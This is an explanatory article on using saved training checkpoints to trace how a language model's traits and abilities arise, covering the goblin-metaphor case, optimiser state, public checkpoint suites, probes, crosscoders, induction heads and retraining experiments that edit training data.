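# Using training checkpoints to trace where a trained model's properties come from

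## Checkpoints, gradient descent and the question of where a model's properties come from

A neural network computes its outputs using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through a long series of small changes, and developers save copies of them, called checkpoints, along the way. Developers keep checkpoints mainly so that a crashed run can resume from the last one, but a series of checkpoints is also a record of how the finished model developed. Researchers study these checkpoints, and start new training runs from them, to find out where a model's properties came from.

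Developers who find an unwanted trait in a finished model may need to work out which part of training produced it. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one such search. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model produces answers and is trained towards those that a scoring rule rates highly. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the rule meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them.

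That explained the goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but not why they also appeared without it, since the rule applied only in the Nerdy condition. So OpenAI plotted how often the creatures appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. The habit had apparently spread from responses with the prompt to responses without it.

### The update rule and what a checkpoint holds

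Training needs a number that measures how badly the model is doing, called the loss. For a language model learning to predict text, the loss is low when the model gives high probability to the word that actually comes next. The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone went up slightly. Moving all the weights a little way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would cost far too much, so each step uses a small random batch:

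$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is the batch, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that scales each step. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 2, and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is $0.50 - 0.01 \times 2 = 0.48$. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD ("stochastic" because the batches are random).

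Adding up all the steps gives the final weights as the initial weights minus a sum of small updates:

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t)$$

The contributions of different batches aren't independent, because each gradient depends on the weights at that moment, and so on every batch before it. Removing one early batch changes all the later updates as well.

Developers of large language models mostly use a variant of gradient descent called Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares, and it moves the weight by $\eta \, m / (\sqrt{v} + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The next step depends on $m$ and $v$ as well as on the weights. These two averages, called the optimiser's state, take up twice as much room as the weights. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper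 on storing checkpoints efficiently, warns that leaving them out of a checkpoint can cause large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes.

A checkpoint that holds only weights is enough to study what the model did at that step, but not to continue the run exactly as it would have gone. Public checkpoints often lack the optimiser state needed for that. *Weibull Weight-Scale Parameter Evolution under AdamW Training Dynamics* (2026) offers a partial workaround, which is to fit a smooth curve through the saved weights and use it to estimate the missing single-step updates. On test runs where the true optimiser state was available, the estimates were 6 to 8% too low.

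### A training run as a function

A whole run can be written in one line:

$$\theta_T = A(\theta_0, D, R)$$

$\theta_0$ is the initial weights, which a random number generator produces. $D$ is the sequence of training data. $R$ is the recipe, meaning everything the developers choose apart from the random numbers: architecture, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, schedule and data mixture. Data come into both $D$ and $R$ because developers choose the mixture, but the exact order of the examples is usually random. A single number, the seed, typically fixes both the initial weights and that order.

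Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, use nearly the same notation and build $A$ from one step repeated many times. Each step turns the current training state (weights plus any optimiser averages) into the next. If the step is deterministic, researchers don't need to save every state, because they can recreate the state at step 5,400 by loading the one from step 5,000 and replaying 400 steps. Large runs are seldom deterministic in practice. *OPEN-1B* (2026) points out that even models with fully public recipes are not exactly reproducible, because training is nondeterministic. Processors may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. Strictly, numerical noise is therefore another input to $A$.

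The initial weights, the data and the developers' design choices are the inputs to this function and three of the candidate causes of a trait. An experimenter can change one of them, hold the others fixed, and see whether the trait goes away.

The fourth candidate, inductive bias, is a property of the function $A$ rather than an input to it. A large network can usually fit its training data in a vast number of ways, which agree on the training examples and disagree elsewhere. $A$ returns one of them, and inductive bias is its tendency to return some kinds of solution rather than others. Experimenters can't remove this bias to see what is left. They can only replace one bias with another by changing the recipe, for example by using a different optimiser. This is also why people conflate design choices with inductive bias: developers choose the optimiser, but they generally have to discover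 what it favours.

The goblin case shows how hard these causes can be to separate. The scoring rule was a design choice, but it applied only under the Nerdy prompt, so it was compatible both with a model that mentions goblins only under that prompt and with one that mentions them everywhere. Training produced something closer to the second, which looks like an effect of inductive bias. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and it describes a loop in which model-written text from one round of training is used in a later one. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, so it is unclear how much each had contributed.

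The notation fits reinforcement learning slightly less well, because much of the data in that stage is the model's own output and so depends on the weights. The developers supply the prompts and the scoring rule.

Even when researchers ask only about data, they must decide what to hold fixed. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two effects that researchers often confuse: an example's average effect if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained, and its effect in the run that actually produced the model. Examples seen late in training have more influence on the finished model, so the same document can have a large effect in that run but almost none on average.

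### Weights are not behaviour

$A$ outputs a list of numbers, but a trait like goblin-mentioning is part of the model's behaviour. Parameter space is the set of all possible weight settings, and function space is the set of input-output behaviours those settings produce. ("Model space" can mean either.) Many points in parameter space correspond to the same point in function space, so two models can have very different weights and behave identically.

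*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) uses a toy model to show that two models can behave identically now but train differently from here on. The toy model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and outputs their product, so the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give 1. If the loss is half the square of the product, training pushes the product towards zero. From either setting, Adam's first step lowers each weight by the learning rate, say 0.01. The product falls from 1 to 0.99 × 0.99, about 0.98, in the first model and to 9.99 × 0.09, about 0.90, in the second, so after one step they no longer compute the same function.

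Real language models have the same redundancy. In a transformer, the standard architecture, certain pairs of weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so multiplying one by a constant and dividing the other by it leaves the output unchanged. Kim did this to a checkpoint of a model with 123.8 million weights and resumed training. The loss barely changed at the restart, but by the end of training, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 3.78 points higher than in the unmodified run. Rebalancing the pairs during training removed almost all of this increase.

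A large change in the weights between checkpoints may leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Two checkpoints that perform identically on every behavioural test may also develop differently with further training, so behavioural tests can't fully replace the saved weights.

Two models can give the same outputs on all the training data but different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. The question of path dependence is whether the details of a training run determine which of these models it produces.

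### The argument for looking at training

Most interpretability research, which studies the insides of neural networks, examines only the finished model. The researcher Naomi Saphra objected to this in *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient in 2023. For centuries, she recounts, Europeans believed that a cuckoo's egg in the nest honoured the host bird by letting it show Christian hospitality, which it did by feeding the guest more devotedly than its own evicted chicks. This story fit all the observations, and only the evolutionary history of such parasites makes it clear that the host is being tricked. Saphra thinks that explanations of finished networks could likewise fit the observations and be wrong. A structure inside a model may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of something else that happened during training.

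Her remedy, which takes little effort, is to apply the same analysis to several earlier checkpoints before believing an explanation. She had needed it in her own work, when she and her coauthors trained text classifiers many times with different seeds and found that the finished models fell into distinct clusters, which handled new inputs differently. They suspected that some runs had become trapped in one region of parameter space, but one cluster might have been just an earlier stage of the other, made up of slower runs. They could not tell which from the final models alone. The checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, which supports trapping. Some other runs did move to the better cluster, so the slow-run explanation wasn't entirely wrong.

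A better-known case concerns neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. When researchers intervened during training to stop these neurons from forming, performance improved, Saphra said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), even though the neurons look like just what a classifier would need. The case also shows the limit of her remedy, watching training, because the intervention is what revealed that the neurons were dispensable. Saphra grants in the essay that watching training does not by itself establish causes, and that some simple claims about a finished model require no knowledge of its history.

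By 2026 the argument had broadened from a warning about method to a research programme. In a position paper, Biderman, Saphra and colleagues criticise developers for asking how to remove bad behaviour with further training when they could ask "why did the model develop this behavior and how could it have been avoided?" They call this habit "fix it in post", after the film industry's phrase for leaving problems to the editing stage. One of their examples is DALL-E 2, an image generator that mostly drew white men when asked for a CEO. OpenAI added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them, which changed the pictures but not the model's bias. Biderman and colleagues instead want a theory of training that would let developers predict, redirect and eventually design what a training run produces.

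The paper responds to the objection that people are using these systems now, and patches reduce harm now. The goblin case supports this. GPT-5.5 had already started training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company instructed that model to leave the creatures out. But the patch did not fix the cause, and OpenAI could remove the reward responsible only because somebody had traced the behavior to it. Biderman and colleagues accept short-term fixes and argue for supplementing them.

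Sceptics also doubt that anything as messy as neural network training allows a useful theory. The main counterexample is scaling laws, formulas that forecast a model's final loss fairly well from its size and computing budget. They are a real success, but they are of limited use for explaining a model's properties, because loss is a single average over a great deal of text and two models with the same loss can behave quite differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, also finds that most interpretability research still treats the trained model as static.

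### Which checkpoints are public

Outsiders can do this work only on models whose developers publish intermediate checkpoints. Much of it uses the suite that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Pythia*. The suite has language models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, each trained once on a public text collection called the Pile and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. Every run has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step to step 143,000. The early checkpoints are closer together because a lot changes quickly at the start of training. Within each version of the Pile, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, and the released tools can reconstruct the exact batch at any step. The files do need some checking, since according to *Measuring Structured Predictability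 in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), the checkpoint labelled step 116,000 of the one-billion-weight model holds weights from a different run.

Pythia has one run per size and dataset, so it can't show how much of a result is due to chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine seeds at each of five small model sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, which makes ten runs per size with the originals. A new seed changes the content of the training sequences as well as their order, because the software shuffles documents before cutting them into sequences.

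*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) varies the training data instead. It includes models trained on 25 data recipes (different text collections, or the same ones filtered and mixed differently) at 14 sizes up to one billion weights, with three seeds for each combination of recipe and size. There are 1,050 models and more than 30,000 checkpoints in total, but below the largest size, the runs for the second and third seeds stop a quarter of the way through training.

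The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, is the main source of checkpoints for larger models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes its OLMo 2 models, which have 7, 13 and 32 billion weights and come with their data, code and thousands of checkpoints. Each finished base model is an average of three or four separate runs over the last stretch of training, so the final step in producing it is not a gradient update. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor, whose data, code and checkpoints also cover post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

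The companies with the strongest models publish nothing comparable. They sell access to their flagship models and keep even the final weights private. Companies that release weights generally release only the final ones. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, audited the documentation of 27 such releases, and none disclosed enough about its data or training code to meet their criteria for either. Some smaller models are exceptions. The model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), trained on AMD's chips, was released with checkpoints from every major stage, though one checkpoint per stage is far fewer than 154 per run. OpenAI could plot its goblin curves only because it had the training record in house.

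## What can be read from a sequence of checkpoints

The most direct way to study a series of checkpoints is to give each one the same test and plot the scores against the training step. Test scores measure only the model's outputs, while other methods examine its activations (the numbers it computes internally for a given input), its weights, or the parts that carry out a particular task. Some of these methods reveal changes that test scores miss, but any of them can give the wrong training step for a change.

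### Test scores and split losses

A test item is a prompt with a known answer, and each checkpoint gets one score on it, such as right or wrong. An item can be as small as a single token, the word or word fragment that a language model predicts at each step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Chang and colleagues followed a million tokens of unseen text through five training runs. The models learned frequent tokens earlier, and the loss on individual tokens sometimes rose or fell suddenly.

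Right-or-wrong scores hide partial progress. If training moves the correct token from last place in a vocabulary of 50,257 to second place, accuracy on that item is still zero, as Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) point out in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. In a model they trained, the correct token's average rank improved slightly before accuracy did.

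Loss does reflect such progress, but if hundreds of skills each improve abruptly at different times, the average loss falls smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden gains hidden by a smooth average. They trained a small network to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on 5,000 answer digits every 20 steps. When they grouped digits whose losses fell at similar times, the groups largely matched place value (units, tens and so on). No group isolated carrying, where a 1 comes over from the column to the right. In the best group, only 51% of the digits involved a carry.

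One digit can depend on several skills, so its loss curve mixes their effects. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore also split each change in loss by the direction in which the weights moved:

$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle \, \langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

Here $x$ is one example and $b$ is a direction in parameter space. The first factor is how steeply the loss on $x$ slopes along $b$, and the second is how far training moved the weights along $b$. The directions used were those in which the loss curves most sharply, with a correction added for the curvature. With this split, the best group was 97% carries. About 36% of the groups improved suddenly after step 1,000, by which time the average loss had levelled off. None of the groups based on the ordinary loss did.

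The addition result is convincing because anyone can check which digits involve a carry. On a model trained on Wikipedia, the method also found groups with a grammatical theme, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. But the researchers chose the final labels for these groups by hand and had no list of true skills to compare them with. For each direction, they also discarded the examples whose loss rose along it, which were nearly half of the examples in the addition task. The method needs closely spaced checkpoints and a lot of computation, and Kangaslahti and colleagues tried it only on models of up to 40 million weights.

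### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input and predicts a label, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Researchers train a probe at each checkpoint, and its accuracy shows whether a simple classifier can extract that information from the activations. It may be able to do so well before the information affects the model's output.

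The delay can arise in the last step of the computation. A language model ends with a matrix called the readout, which has one row of weights $w_v$ for each token $v$. The token's score, or logit, is the product $h \cdot w_v$, where $h$ is the final activation. If a prime marks the values at a later checkpoint, the score changes by

$$h' \cdot w'_v - h \cdot w_v = (h' - h) \cdot w_v + h' \cdot (w'_v - w_v)$$

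so a model can start giving the right answer because its activations improved, because its readout improved, or both. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separated the two by combining activations from one checkpoint with the readout of another. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the one-billion-weight Pythia model at step 1,000 scored "is" above "are". When they fed the same activations to the final checkpoint's readout, "are" came out ahead.

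Probes gave the same result more generally. In two Pythia models, they could distinguish singular from plural subjects before the model's own readout, or that of any other intermediate checkpoint, picked the right verb. He and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. With a higher rate, the outputs caught up with the activations sooner, and the final loss barely changed. They trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the difference. Still, when a model starts to pass a test early in training, that may be when its readout caught up with information already in its activations.

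A probe can also err in the other direction, by finding information that the rest of the network never uses or by learning the task itself. He and colleagues guarded against the second problem by also training probes on the untrained network, on the prompt's tokens alone and on random numbers. These controls don't show whether the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

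### Similarity between checkpoints

Researchers can compare checkpoints' weights without test data. In *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, Singh, He and colleagues (2025) treat each checkpoint's weights as one long vector and compute the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. These similarities form a square matrix covering the whole run, with one row and one column for each checkpoint.

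For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million weights, the average similarity was 0.764. The direction of the weights changed a lot in the first 30 of 90 passes through the data and little after that, although the weights kept moving. The training recipe cut the learning rate tenfold at pass 30, which may explain part of this slowdown, so the slowdown alone does not show that the network had settled on its solution by then.

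A map of weights also reveals little about behaviour. Kim's rescaling would lower the similarity without changing the outputs, while a small movement in the right direction can add a skill. High similarity isn't a sign of good training either. When Singh and colleagues switched off two standard parts of the recipe, momentum and weight decay, average similarity rose to 0.979 and accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points. (The local learning coefficient, another measure of a checkpoint's weights, describes the shape of the loss surface around them.)

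### Circuits and the case of induction heads

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. To follow a circuit through training, researchers need prompts that exercise the task and a score for each component at each checkpoint. The best-known example involves attention heads, the components of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head attends to the earlier "B" and makes the model more likely to predict "B" next. It usually relies on another head, in an earlier layer, that records at each token which token came before it.

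To find induction heads, researchers give the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it, and measure how strongly each head attends from each token in the copy to the token that followed it in the original. Olsson and colleagues applied such measurements to many checkpoints in 2022. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, induction heads formed abruptly in their models, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the loss curve had a small bump and the models became much better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to improve predictions. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a passage minus the loss on the 50th, and argued that induction heads were largely responsible for the improvement.

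Later work has made the timing more predictable. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with different batch sizes $B$ (passages per update) and context sizes $C$ (tokens per passage), and fitted a formula for the number of updates before induction heads form:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates (about 46 million tokens) for a batch of 16 and about 1,300 updates (about 170 million tokens) for a batch of 128. With the larger batch, induction heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens. Predictions and observations correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference.

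Whether induction heads form at all depends on the data. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. No induction heads appeared when either was too low, and reliability mattered more than frequency.

The abruptness depends partly on the scale at which the change is viewed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became induction-like, and their contributions added up to a sharp change in the model's behaviour. In a simpler setting, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small transformer to 19 adjustable quantities and found that three of them, which together make up an induction head, drove the drop in loss.

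The claim about in-context learning also needed revision. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracked another type of attention head, function-vector heads, which represent the task demonstrated by a few worked examples in the prompt. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Some function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Accuracy on tasks with worked examples began to rise when induction heads appeared, kept rising gradually through the rest of training, and came to depend most on function-vector heads. So induction heads may have been both a precursor to this ability and a part of it.

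Attention heads can change function during training, so picking one in the finished model and tracing it backwards is risky. An earlier checkpoint may run the same algorithm on other heads, and the trace would then make the algorithm look absent. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that high-level mechanisms stay much the same across checkpoints even when individual components change.

### Crosscoders

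Sparse dictionaries can reveal patterns that nobody was looking for, whereas circuit studies usually begin with a task chosen in advance. A sparse dictionary rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, out of many thousands. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable pattern, such as plural nouns. If researchers fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint, they have to match features between dictionaries, and they often do so incorrectly because dictionaries trained from different seeds learn partly different features.

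A crosscoder avoids the matching problem because it is a single dictionary for all the checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, were among the first to use one in this way. For a token $x$, the crosscoder takes in the activations $a^t(x)$ from every checkpoint $t$, computes one shared list of feature strengths $f(x)$, and uses it to reconstruct each checkpoint's activation:

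$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t W^t_{\text{enc}}\, a^t(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^t(x) = W^t_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^t_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. Training the crosscoder minimises

$$\sum_t \big\lVert a^t(x) - \hat a^t(x)\big\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_t \sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert W^t_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\big)$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises each feature in use through $\Omega$, which grows with the feature's strength and the length of its direction vector $W^t_{\text{dec},i}$. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

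A feature has the same strength at all checkpoints but a separate direction vector at each. If an early checkpoint doesn't use a feature, a long vector there would make the reconstruction less accurate and incur an extra penalty, so training shrinks it almost to zero. A vector that grows from near zero to full length between steps 1,000 and 5,000 therefore indicates that the feature appeared in that interval. If the vector shrinks again, the feature is fading, and if it keeps its length but changes direction, the feature has rotated.

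Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. Some features existed in the untrained network and faded later. Most others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually, and usually lasted. Around the same step, most features also rotated until they were almost at right angles to their old directions.

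Ge and colleagues infer two phases of training from this. In the first, the model learns little more than how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which, and the loss quickly falls to about the lowest level these statistics allow. Most features form only in the second phase. The evidence for the first phase is good, since they compared the model's predictions with the actual frequencies. The second is harder to judge, because a sparse dictionary may be poor at describing whatever structure the network has before that phase.

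They also tested whether the features affect behaviour. In sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to match the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". They estimated each feature's contribution by multiplying its strength by the rate at which the model's preference for the right verb changed with it. Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" came later. Removing a few dozen of the top features disrupted the model's performance on the task, and keeping only a few dozen largely preserved it. These results show that the crosscoder's features causally affect behaviour, though only on simple tasks.

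To check the vector lengths, Ge and colleagues trained probes to predict when each feature was active. A probe's error tended to be lower at checkpoints where the feature's vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. A crosscoder can still be misread in several ways. It finds features even in an untrained network, so finding a feature doesn't prove that the network has learned anything. It sometimes splits one pattern into two. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compares two or three checkpoints at a time, also found more dead features (features that never activate) when the checkpoints were further apart in training.

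Dates from crosscoders can also disagree with dates from circuits. Ge and colleagues found that most induction features, which respond to a token in a pair that has occurred before, emerge between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The heads that carry out induction appear around step 1,000. Both dates may be right, since a head can start copying long before the network has specialised features for it, so the date when a model learned induction depends on whether one measures heads or features.

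### A temporary failure that the finished model conceals

The methods so far mostly describe abilities that a model gains and keeps. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied an ability that got worse before it improved. The task is to continue a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is Mary, the name that occurs once. They compared the model's scores for the two names, so random guessing would be right half the time.

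The 160-million-weight Pythia model's accuracy began near 50%, fell to 32% at step 2,000 and later rose almost to 100%. Its loss on ordinary text fell throughout this period, so the average loss gave no sign of the dip. Accuracy also dipped in nine more runs from PolyPythias, in which the seed, the data order or the initial weights differed. Its lowest point averaged 27.7% and was below 50% in every run. During the dip in the original run, the model's most likely next token was neither of the two names on almost 99% of prompts. The model was ranking the wrong name above the right one when both were unlikely, which an ordinary test of its output would hardly have detected.

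Dahiya and Blondin then replaced the second "John" with a third name. In all nine runs this shifted the scores towards the once-mentioned name, by 1.08 logits on average. After the edit both original names occur once, so neither is a better answer and the model should score them about equally. In the original run, accuracy rose from 31% to 50%, roughly as expected. The repetition was therefore pushing the model towards the wrong name. The edit alone doesn't show which part of the network was responsible, and it changes the name as well as removing the repetition.

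A set of attention heads seemed to favour the repeated name. Replacing each head's output with its average on prompts without a repeated name improved the preference for the right name in all four models tested. Changing only what these heads read at the first "John" made them favour the substituted name, so they were copying the name they read there.

In the finished model, another head lowers the repeated name's score. This head gave less than 1% of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000. Dahiya and Blondin moved the head's final weights into the step-2,000 checkpoint and changed nothing else. Accuracy rose from 32% to 69%, and the gap between the two names' scores moved about a third of the way to its final value. The dip seems to occur because copying develops before the suppression that corrects it. It is unknown why copying develops first.

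Inspecting only the final model would have missed the dip and given a misleading account of the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin disrupted the activations at the second "John" in the finished model, its preference for the right answer collapsed, so information at that point helps. The same disruption at step 2,000 improved the preference. They found similar reversals in GPT-2 and OLMo models, but showed the full sequence of copying, then suppression, only in three Pythia models.

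### Spacing, metrics and shared causes

Several of these findings have similar dates. In Pythia, induction heads appear and features rotate around step 1,000, and the readout reorganises itself between steps 512 and about 1,600. But Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so events hundreds of steps apart can end up with the same date, which makes the agreement less striking. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how the language model BERT learns grammar, gives a similar warning about several skills that seemed to improve at once late in training, where its checkpoints were further apart. Wide spacing can also hide an event completely. The first checkpoint of the original OLMo models comes after 4 billion tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues think induction heads have probably formed by then.

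The choice of metric can also create a jump. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many abilities of language models seemed to appear suddenly because the scoring was all-or-nothing, while the probability of the right answer had been rising smoothly. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this explains some cases but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures and inside networks. A jump that appears only in accuracy deserves more suspicion than one that also appears in the loss on individual examples.

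Even when two changes are dated perfectly and happen together, both may result from a third. One candidate in early training is the warm-up, the initial period when the learning rate rises to its full value. In the small models that He and colleagues trained on Pythia's data, the warm-up normally lasted 1,430 steps, so it ended close to when the events in Pythia occur. Examining the saved checkpoints would not settle whether the warm-up matters. Olsson and colleagues faced the same difficulty with induction heads and in-context learning, so they altered the network to make induction heads easier to form and trained it again. Single-layer models normally never develop much in-context learning, but the altered ones did, and in deeper models in-context learning improved earlier.

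## Rerunning training from a checkpoint to establish causes

Olsson and colleagues had to train their altered networks from the start because they had changed the architecture. Researchers can make other changes, such as removing some documents or adding a penalty to the loss, partway through a run. To test one, they load a checkpoint, start several new runs, or branches, from it, and make the change in only some of them. Every branch has the same history up to the checkpoint, so a consistent difference between the two groups must come from the change.

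### Defining and measuring an effect

Let $P(\theta)$ be a measured property of the model with weights $\theta$, such as its accuracy on a set of questions. The causal effect of a change $c$ at step $t$ is the property's average over branches with the change, minus its average over branches without it:

$$\Delta_t(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\theta_T) \mid \theta_t, c\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(\theta_T) \mid \theta_t, \text{no change}\big]$$

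Both averages are over the random choices after step $t$, and $T$ is the step at which researchers measure the property. The definition is counterfactual because the unchanged branches show what would have happened without the change.

The unchanged branches also give the noise floor, the amount the property varies between runs that differ only in their random choices. If the property's standard deviation across these runs is $s$ and each group has $n$ branches, the difference between the two group averages has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. With $s = 3$ points and five branches per group, the standard error is 1.9 points, so a measured effect of 2 points could easily be chance, but one of 10 points almost certainly isn't. For a true effect of size $\Delta$ to equal two standard errors, each group needs about $8s^2/\Delta^2$ branches. With the same $s$, that is 18 branches for a 2-point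 effect and 72 for a 1-point effect.

Researchers also have to decide which random choices may vary. If both groups see the same batches in the same order, the effects of that order mostly cancel out when the groups are compared. This makes small effects easier to detect, but the result applies only to that order. Reshuffling the data for every branch gives a noisier estimate of the average effect across orders. Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging over seeds is a theoretical commitment, because it treats whatever is peculiar to one seed as noise rather than something to explain.

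### What an exact rerun needs

An unchanged branch should reproduce the original run as closely as possible. Researchers therefore need the weights, the optimiser's state, the data order, and nearly deterministic arithmetic.

The optimiser's state matters most in the first few steps after a restart. Without it, Adam's first step moves every weight by about the full learning rate, however small the gradient. This disturbs the changed and unchanged branches alike, so the difference between them is still a causal effect. But because that effect is measured in disturbed runs, it may not match the effect in the run that produced the model.

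Data order means the exact contents of each batch. Training software packs documents end to end into fixed-length sequences, so swapping one document for a longer one shifts all the text after it in that sequence. To change only one document, researchers therefore need a replacement with the same number of tokens. They also need the step number, because most recipes change the learning rate on a schedule.

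Even with these precautions, reruns differ. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated the same stretch of pretraining from the same starting state and got different results, which they attribute to splitting the work across many processors. A single unchanged rerun is therefore not a reliable baseline, even when only rounding varies.

### Editing the training data

*Rewriting History* gives a general procedure for testing whether particular documents cause a behaviour. Researchers select test items on which the model shows the behaviour at some checkpoint. They then search the batches just before that checkpoint for documents that match those items. Finally, they alter the matching documents and retrain from the previous checkpoint. A change in the behaviour counts as a causal effect even if the behaviour doesn't disappear and the documents are not its only cause.

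Nadkarni and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 models with about 1 and 7 billion weights. In one study, they looked at facts that link two names, such as Paris and France. They counted a fact as learned at the first checkpoint where the model picked the right answer from a list and kept doing so at later checkpoints. They hypothesized that the model learns such a fact from documents that mention both names. To test this, they replaced those documents with unrelated ones and reran the last 500 training steps before that checkpoint for the smaller model and the last 150 for the larger. They ran five branches per condition.

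When the researchers removed the documents with both names, which were at most 4.7% of the documents in those batches, accuracy fell on the target facts and hardly changed on other facts. But accuracy on the target facts stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that kind of fact. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers removed every document that mentioned either name, which meant replacing 17 to 44% of the documents. Even this large edit hardly changed accuracy on other facts, so it doesn't seem to have harmed the model in general.

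They also tried the reverse, moving documents with both names forward from the next batches. Accuracy on facts the model had not yet learned rose in every case but never reached 100%, although in the original run the model had learned all of these facts by the following checkpoint.

Exam-style questions often don't contain a pair of names to search for, so Nadkarni and colleagues used search methods to find matching documents. One method, BM25, scores documents by the keywords they share with the question and its answer. The team replaced the 1,000 best matches for each question and ran three branches per condition. The table gives the percentage of target questions that each model answered correctly.

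| Question set | Model size | Retrained on original data | Retrained without keyword matches | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1 billion | 89.8 | 76.0 | 26.9 |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8 | 46.8 | 26.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 1 billion | 88.7 | 70.2 | 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0 | 65.3 | 27.6 |
| SciQ | 1 billion | 89.8 | 48.3 | 25.0 |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6 | 50.6 | 25.0 |

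Unchanged branches, which are retrained on the original data, are necessary because retraining alone can lower a model's score. Nadkarni and colleagues picked questions that the model got right in the original run, so its original score was 100% by construction. Retraining on the same data lowered the score to between 78% and 90%. The 7-billion-weight model scored 65.3% on OpenBookQA after retraining without some documents. Removing those documents would seem to lower the score by about 35 points if this result were compared with the original run, but the drop is 12.7 points relative to the unchanged branches.

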